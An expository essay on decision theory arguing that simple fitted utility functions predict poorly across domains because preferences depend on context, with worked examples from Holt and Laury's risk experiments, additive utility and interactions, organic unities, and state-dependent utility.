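# Why Context-Dependent Preferences Make Simple Utility Functions Unreliable for Predicting Choices Across Domains

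## Utility functions, fitted preference models and the argument in outline

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists, psychologists and philosophers use utility functions to describe what people want. Economists also use them to predict what people will choose, such as an insurance policy, a way of getting to work, or one gamble over another. To make these predictions, they write a formula with a few adjustable parameters and estimate the parameters from recorded choices. The result is a fitted preference model. Such a model can predict well for decisions like those it was fitted to and badly for others. One plausible explanation, though it is easy to overstate, is that an option's value depends on many things the formula leaves out.

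### Preferences and the functions that represent them

Someone who prefers tea to coffee considers tea more desirable or, on a reading popular among economists, would choose it over coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions on preferences. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when preferences meet both conditions, because the options can then be ranked from worst to best, with ties allowed, and each rank can be given a number.

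This result is a representation theorem. It guarantees that consistent preferences have some utility function, but not that the function is simple. A person can rank ten options without ties in 3,628,800 ways. Each ranking has a utility function, but if the ranking follows no pattern, the only way to write the function down is to list ten numbers.

The numbers so far carry only order. To measure how much better one option is than another, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used lotteries. Suppose a person ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok sits three quarters of the way up a scale that runs from Amsterdam at 0 to Cardiff at 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added two conditions.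 Continuity says, roughly, that some mixture of a better and a worse outcome is exactly as good as any outcome in between. Independence says that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Anyone who meets all four conditions can be represented as choosing the lottery with the highest expected utility, the probability-weighted sum

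EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where outcome x₁ has probability p₁, and so on. Only the zero and the unit of u are arbitrary.

"Can be represented as" is a weak phrase, and philosophers disagree about how much it implies. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems neither establish what a person's utilities are nor show that a rational person must maximise expected utility. Prediction doesn't require a stronger reading of the phrase, but the theorem doesn't specify the shape of u, which a forecaster needs.

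### Expected utility, prospect theory and the logit model

Many people make choices that violate the independence axiom of expected utility. In a problem due to the economist Maurice Allais, someone draws one of a hundred tickets. The first choice is between $2,400 for certain and a gamble in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. The second is between a gamble in which 34 tickets pay $2,400 and one in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, with the rest paying nothing. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 tickets in the second. If u(0) = 0, the first preference requires u(2400) > 0.33u(2500) + 0.66u(2400), or 0.34u(2400) > 0.33u(2500). The second requires the reverse, so no utility function u over amounts of money fits both.

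Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, changed two ingredients. Value attaches to gains and losses, measured from a reference point, instead of to final wealth, and decision weights take the place of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) describe the value function as concave for gains (each further dollar adds less), convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. For a lottery that pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) gives the later, "cumulative" version of the theory in one line:

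w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂),

where v is the value function and w turns probabilities into weights. With w(p) = p, the line has the same form as expected utility. Researchers usually allow v and w a parameter or two each.

Neither formula allows for the fact that people who look alike on paper choose differently. Random utility models do. In the version that the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, a person gets utility v(i) + ε(i) from option i. The first term is systematic and depends on recorded features such as travel time and cost; the second is random. Earlier psychologists had taken choice itself to be a matter of chance. As the background paper for the Nobel Prize (2000) in economics explains, McFadden instead treated each person's choice as determinate and located the randomness in what the analyst does not know. The random term is thus where latent factors go, the influences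 on choice that no one recorded. If the random terms are independent across options and follow a particular bell-like distribution, the probability of choosing i takes the logit form:

P(i) = exp(σv(i)) / [exp(σv(1)) + exp(σv(2)) + … + exp(σv(n))].

When σv is higher by 1 for one of two options, people choose that option about 73% of the time. The number σ shrinks as the random terms spread out. Only the product σv enters the formula, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a population has weak tastes or has strong tastes and many unrecorded influences. The formula also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. McFadden himself pointed out that this is hard to believe when a new option closely resembles an existing one.

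### One parameter fitted to ten choices

An experiment in Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002) shows how fitting works and where it can go wrong. People made ten choices between two lotteries. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. Both options have a 1/10 chance of paying the higher amount in the first choice, 2/10 in the second, and so on up to certainty in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the average payoff chooses A four times and then switches to B, while a more cautious person switches later.

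A common formula for risk aversion is u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), with one parameter, r. At r = 0 the person is neutral towards risk, and a higher r means more aversion. For someone who chooses A six times and then B four times, Holt and Laury calculate that r lies between 0.41 and 0.68. Setting r = 0.5 makes utility proportional to the square root of money. In the sixth choice A then scores 0.6√2.00 + 0.4√1.60 = 1.35, and B scores 0.6√3.85 + 0.4√0.10 = 1.30. In the seventh A scores 1.37 and B scores 1.47, so the model correctly predicts this person's switch to B.

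The fitted function also predicts her choices about new gambles, such as a coin toss that pays $16 or $4. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, which is the square root of 9, so she should find it exactly as good as $9 for certain. Any r in the interval puts that amount between about $8.60 and $9.20, so she should turn down $7 offered instead of the toss.

Most of the precision in that prediction comes from the formula rather than from her ten answers. Another one-parameter formula in common use, u(x) = 1 − exp(−ax), also reproduces all ten answers when a = 0.4, but gives the coin toss a value of $5.71. Every a that fits her answers gives a value between about $5.30 and $6.20, so this model predicts that she takes the $7. The ten answers give no reason to prefer one formula over the other, because no payoff among them exceeded $3.85.

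Holt and Laury's own experiment tested the effect of larger payoffs. Under the power formula, multiplying every payoff by 20 multiplies every utility by the same factor, so choices should not change. Under the exponential formula with a = 0.2, a person who makes five safe choices at low stakes should make nine at twenty times the stakes. The average rose from 5.2 safe choices to 6.0 when Holt and Laury paid the larger sums in cash, and fell back to 5.3 when the stakes came down again. At ninety times the stakes, with only 18 participants, it reached 7.2. The power formula predicted too little change and the exponential formula too much. When the ninetyfold payoffs were hypothetical, the same 18 people averaged 5.3, no different from their low-stakes choices. Participants always met the low stakes first, so the order of the tasks could have affected the results, but *Measuring Risk Aversion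 Model Independently* confirms the effect of higher stakes with Holt and Laury's method and finds it robust to order.

Holt and Laury then fitted a hybrid of the two formulas, with a second parameter for risk and a third for noise, and it matched most of the averages closely. Their estimates imply a relative risk aversion (the quantity that r measures) of about 0.30 at $2 and 1.21 at $180. The r fitted at low stakes therefore described a person's caution only when a few dollars were at stake.

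### Same data, new people, new domain

"Does the model predict well?" can mean at least three things, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

In the least demanding test, the analyst sets aside some of the recorded choices, fits the model to the rest and predicts the ones held back. This test assumes that the fitting data and the test data come from the same distribution, as Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*. Passing shows that the model has found a pattern in that distribution, but not whether the pattern holds in any other.

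Predicting for new people is harder because tastes differ. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* illustrates this with certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts that people find as good as a lottery. Different people name different amounts for the same lottery, so a formula that gives one prediction per lottery cannot be right for all of them. It may still be right on average, and that average may carry over to other groups.

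Prediction is hardest in a new domain. A domain here is a class of decisions that share a type of outcome, a setting, a population and a way of asking. Andrews and colleagues give the example of fitting risk attitudes to insurance choices and then using them to predict how people spread their consumption over good and bad times, which changes several of these features at once. They call the resulting prediction error transfer error, defined as the model's average error on a sample from a domain that supplied none of the data used to fit it. In their own application, each domain is a different pool of experimental subjects, often with a different set of lotteries, which is a smaller change than going from insurance to consumption.

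A large transfer error does not by itself show that preferences depend on context. In *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, the economist Nathaniel Wilcox simulated people whose attitudes to risk never changed. He fitted a model to 100 choices by each simulated person and used it to predict 50 choices over a different set of payoffs. The true choice probabilities would have explained 60 to 70% of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer option, but the fitted models explained barely 10%. One hundred choices were too few to estimate the parameters precisely, and the resulting errors look much like those a shift in attitudes would produce. Researchers therefore need to rule out estimation error before they attribute a bad prediction to context.

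### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. The value of an option depends on what it is combined with, on the circumstances, on the menu (the set of options available) and on the way of asking.
2. Many of these factors are missing from the model.
3. Fitting treats the missing factors as constant, so the parameters absorb the values those factors had in the data.
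4. In other domains the factors take other values.

Therefore a fitted preference model predicts reliably only where the missing factors stay much the same.

A little notation makes the third step easier to check. Write U(x, c) for the true value of an option with recorded features x when the missing factors stand at c, and V(x; θ) for the model's value with fitted parameters θ, on the same scale. Suppose the missing factors stood at c₀ in the data and stand at c₁ in the new domain. The model's error there splits into two parts:

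V(x; θ) − U(x, c₁) = [V(x; θ) − U(x, c₀)] + [U(x, c₀) − U(x, c₁)].

The first bracket is the model's error in the original context, c₀. Held-out choices measure this error, and more data or a better formula can reduce it. The second bracket is the effect of the change in the missing factors. Held-out choices carry no information about this effect because c equalled c₀ in all of them. A factor can have a large effect that is undetectable in a data set where the factor never varied, as with the size of the stakes in the first ten choices made by Holt and Laury's subjects. If a missing factor did vary within the data, the parameters reflect some average of its effects and the random term absorbs the rest.

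The same equation shows a gap in the argument as it is often put, because circumstances can change how good the options are without changing which one people choose. If a missing factor raises the value of every option by the same amount, the second bracket is equal for all options, the ranking does not change, and the model predicts as well as before. For example, good weather that made every route to work equally more pleasant would not change any commuter's route. Premise 1 therefore requires circumstances to affect the differences in value between options by interacting with the options' features. How often and how strongly they do so is an empirical question. Premise 4 is also empirical, and it can be false for a given pair of domains.

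The conclusion also does not imply that people have no utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a shopper who must choose between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend and prefers lemonade when it is hot. A function defined only on drinks will misdescribe her preferences, but one that treats "lemonade in hot weather" and "lemonade in cold weather" as different options may describe them well. Even so, a forecaster who has only data from July, with no temperature readings, will mispredict her choices in January. Whether redescribing options in this way can account for any pattern of behaviour, and with what drawbacks, is a separate dispute.

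Context-dependent preferences are not necessarily irrational. The lemonade drinker, for example, is making no mistake. Some other kinds of context dependence look more like error. Holt and Laury cite experiments by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata in which people asked a high price to sell a lottery, as if they enjoyed risk, but offered a low price to buy one, as if they disliked it. Whether or not this gap is a mistake, a parameter fitted to selling prices will predict buying prices poorly.

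Simple models can still be useful. Before the BART railway opened in the San Francisco area, McFadden's team surveyed local travellers and used logit models to forecast its share of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%. McFadden recalls in ACCESS Magazine that his team forecast 6.3% and that the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. The railway was new, but the people, the city and the daily trip to work were not, so success here is roughly what one would expect from the argument. McFadden adds that the team was partly "right for the wrong reasons" because it had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would keep using the bus. Since the total was accurate, a forecaster who reused those estimates in another city would have had no warning that they were wrong.

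Having few parameters does not by itself explain why simple utility functions are unreliable across domains. Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility and prospect theory with flexible machine-learning methods that have no economic theory built in, and the simple models were more reliable in new subject pools. Extra flexibility lets a model follow the recorded features more closely, but it does not supply information about features that nobody recorded.

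## When the value of a combination is not the sum of its parts

A fitted preference model can record every feature of an option and still mispredict, because the worth of one feature may depend on another. The usual formula leaves no room for this. It uses additive utility, in which the value of a whole is the sum of separate values for its parts:

U(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + … + vₙ(xₙ).

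For a flat, x₁ might be the rent and x₂ the distance from work, and v₁ and v₂ convert each into units of value. Each v can be a curve, so the tenth kilometre may matter less than the second. But the formula excludes interactions, in which the value of one feature depends on the level of another. These interactions are between features of the same option, whereas unrecorded circumstances and rejected options affect its value from outside.

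### Two dishes and two wines

Suppose a diner values beef with red wine at 10, beef with white at 6, fish with red at 5 and fish with white at 9. The additive function that best fits these values by least squares starts from their average of 7.5, then adds 0.5 for beef or subtracts 0.5 for fish, so it scores both beef dinners 8 and both fish dinners 7. It gives the wine no effect because the red dinners and the white dinners both average 7.5. Each score is off by 2, and the function accounts for only one seventeenth of the variation among the four values. A forecaster who read the fitted values would conclude that this diner doesn't care about wine, although switching the wine changes the value of either dish by 4.

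Fitting the function to beef dinners alone gives a model that looks much better. It puts red 4 points above white, matches both beef dinners exactly, and would pass any test on held-out beef dinners. But it also predicts red with fish, when she always chooses white. Even if the forecaster learns that fish with red is worth 5, the model subtracts 4 points for white and values fish with white at 1 instead of 9. The dish never varied in the data, just as the stakes never varied in Holt and Laury's first ten choices.

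No additive function ranks the four dinners correctly, so a different fitting method would not help. If U = f(dish) + g(wine), her choice with beef requires g(red) > g(white), and her choice with fish requires g(white) > g(red).

### What additivity requires of choices

A group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if preferences between options that differ only in that group stay the same whatever the levels of the other features. If this is true of every group, the features are mutually preferentially independent. The diner's preferences violate this condition with a single feature, wine, because which wine she prefers depends on the dish.

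Preferences over a group of features can also depend on the remaining features, even when preferences over each single feature do not. Suppose someone compares temporary jobs only by total pay, which is the hourly wage times the hours, plus a signing bonus. A higher wage, more hours and a bigger bonus are each an improvement whatever the other two are. One job pays $20 an hour with no bonus, and another pays $19 an hour with a $500 bonus. For 100 hours of work, the second job pays more ($2,400 against $2,000), but for 1,000 hours, the first pays more ($20,000 against $19,500). The preference between packages of wage and bonus depends on the hours, so no additive function of the three features can represent this person's preferences.

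The economist Gérard Debreu worked out in 1960 which preferences have an additive utility function. *On Conditional Chisini Means and Risk Measures* (2022) restates his theorem for options described by n numbers. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means roughly that a tiny change in an option cannot turn it from clearly better than another into clearly worse. The features must also be independent in the sense above, so that trade-offs among some never depend on the others. At least three features must be essential, and a feature is essential if changing it sometimes makes an option better or worse. Under these conditions, there is a utility function that adds up a value for each feature, and only its zero and unit are arbitrary.

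The theorem derives amounts of value from conditions that concern only which option a person prefers. *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM* (Bouyssou and Pirlot, 2003) illustrates how this works with a consultant choosing an office. He would accept a commute of 25 minutes instead of 20 if the share of his clients living nearby rose from 70% to 78%. If the share were already 78%, he would want it to rise to 88% for the same five minutes. The two rises are therefore worth the same to him, so v must increase by the same amount over each. Repeating the question marks out the whole scale in steps of equal value. Independence guarantees that his answers don't change with the size or cost of the office.

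With only two features, independence is a weaker requirement, because the only groups to check are the single features. An additive scale then also requires what *A Theory of Network Games Part 1* (2026) calls the hexagon condition. Suppose an employee finds one step up in salary exactly as good as one step up in holiday, and also finds two steps in salary, two in holiday, and one in each all equally good. Under the condition, two steps in salary and one in holiday must then be as good as one in salary and two in holiday. On an additive scale, both come to three steps. With three or more essential features, the condition follows from independence.

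The name comes from geometry. A chart with one feature on each axis can be covered with vertical lines, horizontal lines and curves that join equally good options. An additive function exists if stretching the two axes can turn those curves into parallel straight lines. Debreu explains in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1983), the reprint of his 1960 paper, that his proofs rest on a result about when this transformation is possible, and that a hexagonal figure in the curves is the sign that it is.

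Decision analysts, who help people and organisations choose among complicated options, use the same result. Smith and Dyer (2021), following the textbook by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, state in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that with three or more attributes, an additive function exists if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent. Checking every group of attributes is impractical when the list is long, but a theorem by the economist W. M. Gorman makes this unnecessary. If two overlapping groups are each independent of the attributes outside them, then the same is true of their union, their overlap and the part of each group that is not in the other. With twenty essential attributes, an analyst can therefore check 19 overlapping pairs instead of more than a million groups.

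### How many values a model has to estimate

When independence fails, a model needs more parameters, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of items. If a person can choose any subset of n items, an additive model needs n values, one per item. A model with pairwise interactions needs another n(n − 1)/2, one per pair. A model that allows every possible interaction needs 2ⁿ − 1 values in total, one for each bundle except the empty one, which can serve as zero.

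| Model | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Additive | 10 | 20 |
| With pairwise interactions | 55 | 210 |
| With interactions among up to three items | 175 | 1,350 |
| With all interactions | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |

Each unrestricted value requires at least one observation that bears on it. If someone could state the exact worth of a bundle every ten seconds, she would give enough answers to fit the additive model of 20 items in under four minutes, the pairwise model in 35 minutes, and the full model in 121 days without a break.

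Real data are less informative. A choice between two bundles shows only which one the person preferred, and people don't always choose the same way twice. In Wilcox's simulations, 100 choices were too few to reliably estimate even a simple model of one person's risk attitude.

The data also have to contain the right combinations. If two items always appear together, no amount of data can separate their individual values from their interaction. Rare items cause a similar problem. If each item appears independently in 5% of 10,000 recorded bundles, a given item appears about 500 times, a given pair about 25 times, and a given trio about once. A data set large enough to estimate individual values can therefore be much too small to estimate interactions.

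Analysts who work with many attributes have a strong practical reason to assume additivity. Smith and Dyer describe an additive model with 134 attributes that analysts built to compare 43 concepts for future US Air Force systems. Adding one interaction for each pair of attributes would have required 8,911 more judgements.

### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

Philosophers have debated the same issue about goodness rather than preference. In 1903, G. E. Moore used the term "organic unities" for wholes whose value differs from the sum of the values of their parts. Brown (2020) gives everyday examples in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, such as tasty ingredients that make a disgusting dish, or mediocre footballers who play well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

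Dancy (2003), in *Are there organic unities?*, contrasts two accounts of such cases. On Moore's account, each part keeps the same value in every context, so red wine would be worth the same at every meal, and pairing it with beef would add something extra. On Dancy's own account, a part's value varies with its context, so the wine itself would be worth more beside beef. *Benefits, Holism, and the Aggregation of Value* (2008) rejects Moore's view and holds that the value of a whole does equal the sum of the values of its parts, if each part is valued as it occurs in that whole. All these accounts are compatible with the four dinner values, but none of them lets a forecaster work out the value of fish with white wine from beef dinners alone.

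The dispute affects how people argue in ethics. James Rachels compared a man who drowns his young cousin in the bath with one who plans to do so, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and lets him die. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Kagan (1988) objected to this inference in *The additive fallacy*. He thought it assumed that an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002) explains. On that assumption, a factor that makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other.

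Kagan gave two reasons to doubt this inference. First, one can construct an equally well-matched pair of cases in which the killing does seem far worse, and the same inference would then prove the opposite conclusion. Second, nobody had explained why factors should combine by addition instead of, say, multiplication. If they multiply, a factor makes no difference when the other is zero but can make a large difference when it isn't. Someone who found that red and white wine go equally well with cheese would make a similar mistake if she concluded that the choice of wine doesn't matter with fish.

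Brown replies that the fault lies in a naive version of additivity. If the value of "X and Y" always equalled the value of X plus the value of Y, everything would have a value of zero, because "X and X" is equivalent to X and so the value of X would equal twice itself. The naive rule counts whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule adds up only parts that don't overlap, and he proves that for any values of the wholes, some assignment of values to the parts adds up to them. Additivity alone therefore does not justify inferring from one pair of cases to all others.

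His construction works for the four dinners. The non-overlapping parts are statements that each rule out one dinner. We can assign 0 to "it is not beef with red", 4 to "it is not beef with white", 5 to "it is not fish with red" and 1 to "it is not fish with white". Beef with red makes the last three statements true, and 4 + 5 + 1 = 10. Fish with white makes the first three true, and 0 + 4 + 5 = 9. The sums for the other two dinners also match their values.

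This construction answers Kagan on the definition of additivity, but it doesn't help predict choices, because it needs as many values as there are wholes, and one can find those values only by knowing what every whole is worth. Brown also limits his claim to parts that cannot exist on their own, as is usually the case with propositions. When the parts can exist separately, as two halves of a painting can, he considers additivity a substantive and implausible claim. Steak and wine can also exist separately, since a restaurant can sell either without the other.

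*A Holist Balance Scale* argues that reasons can be weighed against each other even if the weight of each depends on its context. Keeling (2021), in *A dilemma for reasons additivity*, questions whether those weights can simply be added. Sometimes either of two factors is enough to make an act obligatory, and sometimes it takes both. Keeling argues that an additive model of reasons can accommodate one of these patterns but not both. For a forecaster, weights that depend on context raise the same difficulty as interactions, because a weight learned in one context may not hold in another.

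### Which interactions rescaling can remove

Some interactions exist only because of the scale used for the values. Suppose the four dinners were instead worth 12 for beef with red, 6 for beef with white, 4 for fish with red and 2 for fish with white. Red would then add 6 to a beef dinner and only 2 to a fish dinner, which is an interaction. But red doubles the value of both, so it adds the same amount to each on a logarithmic scale. Any increasing transformation of a utility function preserves the ranking, so the logarithm is an additive utility function that represents the same preferences.

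Removing an interaction this way requires care. Smith and Dyer imagine a person who values a life of l years at quality q as q times the square root of l, with consumption held constant. Taking logarithms makes this formula additive. An analyst who doesn't know the formula might ask the person which quality is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The person would naturally answer 0.6, because value is proportional to q for any given length of life. But to build the additive function, the analyst needs 0.447, the midpoint on the logarithmic scale.

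An analyst who records the natural answers gets a weighted sum of q and √l, which can rank lives wrongly. Four years in perfect health, nine years at quality 2/3 and sixteen years at quality 1/2 are equally good for this person, because q√l equals 2 for each. Any weighted sum that scores the first and last equally ranks the nine-year life below them. If the quality of the nine-year life rises to 0.7, it becomes the best of the three, but the weighted sum still ranks it last.

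Rescaling cannot remove an interaction that reverses a preference, because it changes the distances between options but not their order. Suppose some increasing function φ gave φ(U) = f(dish) + g(wine) for the original dinners. Because 10 is greater than 6, φ(10) is greater than φ(6), so g(red) must exceed g(white). But 9 is greater than 5, so g(white) must also exceed g(red), which is a contradiction.

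In a table of two dishes by two wines, such reversals are the only obstacle to an additive function, if we also count cases where a preference becomes indifference. Larger tables can have others. Bouyssou and Pirlot give an example with three levels of each feature, here dishes a, b and c and wines d, e and f. The diner ranks the dishes in that order with every wine, and the wines in that order with every dish. She also prefers a with f to b with e, and b with e to c with d, so an additive function must value a and f together above c and d. But she prefers c with e to b with f, and b with d to a with e. When we add the inequalities for these two preferences, b and e cancel, which puts c and d above a and f. No additive function fits, even though her preferences between dishes and between wines never reverse.

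Rescaling also causes a problem when the model predicts more than a ranking. In a logit model, the odds depend on differences in value. With σ = 1 and the values 12, 6, 4 and 2, the model predicts that people choose red over white more than 99% of the time with beef and 88% of the time with fish. If the values are replaced by their natural logarithms, it predicts 67% with both. The two versions rank the dinners the same way but predict different choice frequencies, so data on frequencies can show that the interaction is real. Choices between lotteries can show it too, because only the zero and unit of an expected utility scale are arbitrary.

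Redefining the features can make values additive even when rescaling them can't. Brown discusses an example that Graham Oddie based on Kant's ethics, in which happiness makes things better if a person is virtuous and worse if she is vicious. Value isn't additive in virtue and happiness here, but it can be if happiness is replaced by getting what one deserves. The values of the original dinners also become exactly additive if each dinner is described by its dish and whether the wine suits it, with 1 extra point for beef and 4 for a suitable wine. But to use this description for a new dish, the forecaster must already know which wine suits it, and she would have learned that from the interaction.

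Even this treatment fails for some patterns. Suppose a pair of shoes is worth something, but the left shoe alone, the right shoe alone and no shoes are all worth nothing. Oddie showed that no division of four such cases into two independent features makes their values additive. Complements of this kind are common among goods that people buy together.

### Whether a few simple interactions are enough

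A defender of simple models can accept all this and still expect most interactions to be weak, or to involve only two features at a time. This defence has some force, because an additive model can be a good approximation even when it is strictly false, as long as the better levels of each feature remain better whatever the other features are. In the rescaled dinners, worth 12, 6, 4 and 2, red wine amplifies the value of beef without reversing any preference. The best additive fit gives 11, 7, 5 and 1, which ranks all four dinners correctly and accounts for 93% of the variation, compared with 6% for the dinners with a reversal.

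Decision analysts treat independence as the normal case. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it "an almost universally accepted hypothesis" in their field, but warn that counterexamples are easy to find. Besides wine, they mention variety: someone may prefer pizza tomorrow if she has steak today, and steak tomorrow if she has pizza today. The popularity of additive models is weak evidence that interactions are small, because analysts would favor these models anyway to avoid the work of estimating interactions.

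Some formulas fall between the additive model and the full one. In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, Keeney (1971) derives more general forms that include additive utility as a special case, and discusses using them as approximations when their assumptions fail. Smith and Dyer describe conditions under which the utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The multiplicative function needs only one more parameter than the additive one, but it still requires mutual preferential independence, so it cannot represent the diner who switches wines.

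If interactions are rare, a model can include only the ones that matter. Suppose 5 of the 190 possible pairs among 20 items interact. Once the analyst knows which 5, the model has 25 values to estimate instead of 210. Finding those pairs takes additional data, but far less than estimating a separate value for each of a million bundles. A well-designed study can therefore handle a modest number of interactions within a single domain.

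Rare interactions can cause more errors in a new domain. A single interaction made the model fitted to beef dinners wrong about every choice of wine with fish. New domains also bring new items. A twenty-first item could interact with any of the first twenty, and earlier choices contain no direct information about those pairs. The forecaster has to assume that the new item will behave like one already in the data, as trout might behave like salmon.

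## Circumstances and unrecorded factors hidden in the parameters

A forecaster who knows that wine interacts with food can record both. But an option's value often depends on circumstances that researchers seldom record, such as the weather, an illness in the family, or how tired the person was when she filled in the questionnaire. The effects of these circumstances end up in the fitted parameters, where they are easy to mistake for stable tastes.

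### Choices reveal probability times utility

The statistician Leonard Savage developed a theory for inferring people's probabilities from their bets. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised a difficulty with it in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (Aumann, 1987). He imagined a man whose wife, whom he loves, needs a dangerous operation. The man can bet $100 on her survival or on a coin toss. Even if he thinks she has only an even chance of surviving, he may well prefer to bet on her survival, because he would hardly enjoy the money without her.

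Suppose winning is worth 10 to him if she lives and 2 if she dies. The bet on her survival then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. The coin wins half the time whether she lives or dies, so that bet has an expected utility of 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 3. An observer who inferred his beliefs from his bets would conclude that he thinks her survival is more likely than heads, although he thinks they are equally likely.

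This is state-dependent utility: the same outcome has a different value in different states of the world. In the notation of HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, the single function u becomes a separate function u_s for each state s. An option that pays x₁ in state 1, x₂ in state 2, and so on is then worth

p₁u₁(x₁) + p₂u₂(x₂) + … + pₙuₙ(xₙ).

Savage replied later that month that a careful description of the consequences would usually remove the difficulty, since $100 with one's wife alive and $100 without her are different consequences. But his theory also requires a person to be able to imagine any consequence in any state. Savage accepted this requirement, which some people find harder to meet than he did, and said he could contemplate a case in which the wife dies medically and is still restored to her husband in good health.

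Each probability in the formula multiplies a utility, and a forecaster can infer only their product from choices. Suppose a woman trades tickets that pay small sums tomorrow, some only if it rains and others only if it stays dry. She consistently values a dollar paid if it rains as much as four dollars paid if it stays dry. In model A, she thinks rain has a probability of 0.5, and a dollar is four times as useful to her when it rains. In model B, money is equally useful to her in both states, but she thinks rain has a probability of 0.8.

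| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Probability of rain | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Value of the payoff in rain | 4 | 2.5 |
| Value of the payoff if dry | 1 | 2.5 |
| Probability × value, rain | 2 | 2 |
| Probability × value, dry | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rain product when P(rain) = 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Dry product when P(rain) = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The two models predict the same choice between any such tickets, so observing more of these choices would not distinguish them. But if a forecast she trusts then puts the probability of rain at 0.2, a rain ticket is worth as much as a dry one under model A and a quarter as much under model B. Many other models would fit her earlier choices equally well, because replacing the probabilities p_s with any other positive probabilities q_s, and the utilities u_s with p_s u_s/q_s, leaves every product of probability and utility unchanged.

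The models disagree only because the forecaster puts 0.2 into both. Suppose instead that the woman sees a clear evening sky, and that this evidence divides the odds of rain by four. In model A the odds fall from 1:1 to 1:4, and in model B they fall from 4:1 to 1:1. Both models then predict that she values the two tickets equally. Her response to evidence therefore cannot show which model is right, and the forecaster needs to know her probabilities from some other source.

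Some forms of state dependence are easier to detect. If rain reversed her preference between two prizes, or made her more cautious about gambles, her choices between tickets that pay only in the rain would show it. A difference in scale, where everything matters more in one state than in another, remains hidden.

Savage's theory avoids the ambiguity by assuming that utility is the same in every state, which selects model B even if model A is true. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, make no assumption about how preferences in different states relate to each other. They add a second set of preferences, over imaginary lotteries that specify the probabilities of the states as well as the prizes. A person might say whether she would rather have rain and $10 or dry weather and $20. But nobody can choose the weather, so these answers are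 hypothetical, and an analyst who uses them is no longer relying on observed choices alone.

### Small worlds and undefined values

Savage had dealt with a milder version of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his example, someone going to a picnic can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. She prefers the bathing suit but would switch if she learned there was no water nearby. Savage answered that the real consequences are things like a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a beach with a new racket while everyone else swims, rather than owning a bathing suit.

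Followed fully, this advice would require a person to plan her whole life at once, with every possibility spelled out. Savage thought no one could do this, even for a picnic. People instead analyse decisions in what he called small worlds, simplified descriptions that lump many possibilities together. In his main example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The obvious analysis treats these as three certain enjoyments, but Jones will get much more out of the convertible if he manages to take a long holiday somewhere warm, and he will regret buying either car if someone in the family falls ill and he needs the cash.

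Suppose, for illustration, that the convertible is worth 10 to Jones with the holiday and 2 without it, the sedan is worth 6 either way, and he puts the chance of the holiday at 60%. In the small world, which leaves out the holiday, the convertible has a utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so he prefers it. If the chance falls to 40%, the convertible's utility falls to 5.2 and he prefers the sedan, though his tastes haven't changed. The 6.8 already includes the probability of the holiday, so it would be the wrong number to use in a larger analysis that treats the holiday as a separate uncertainty.

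Savage worried about a harder case, in which a person's choices in a small world might satisfy all of his axioms and yet imply probabilities that disagree with those she would hold in a more detailed world. He called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm. Model B is an example if model A describes the woman's considered view of the weather, because her choices between tickets fit a rain probability of 0.8 perfectly. Savage thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm, but he admitted that he had no workable test for telling them apart and considered this a reason for caution. Satisfying the axioms is therefore weak evidence that utilities fitted in one small world will hold in a larger one.

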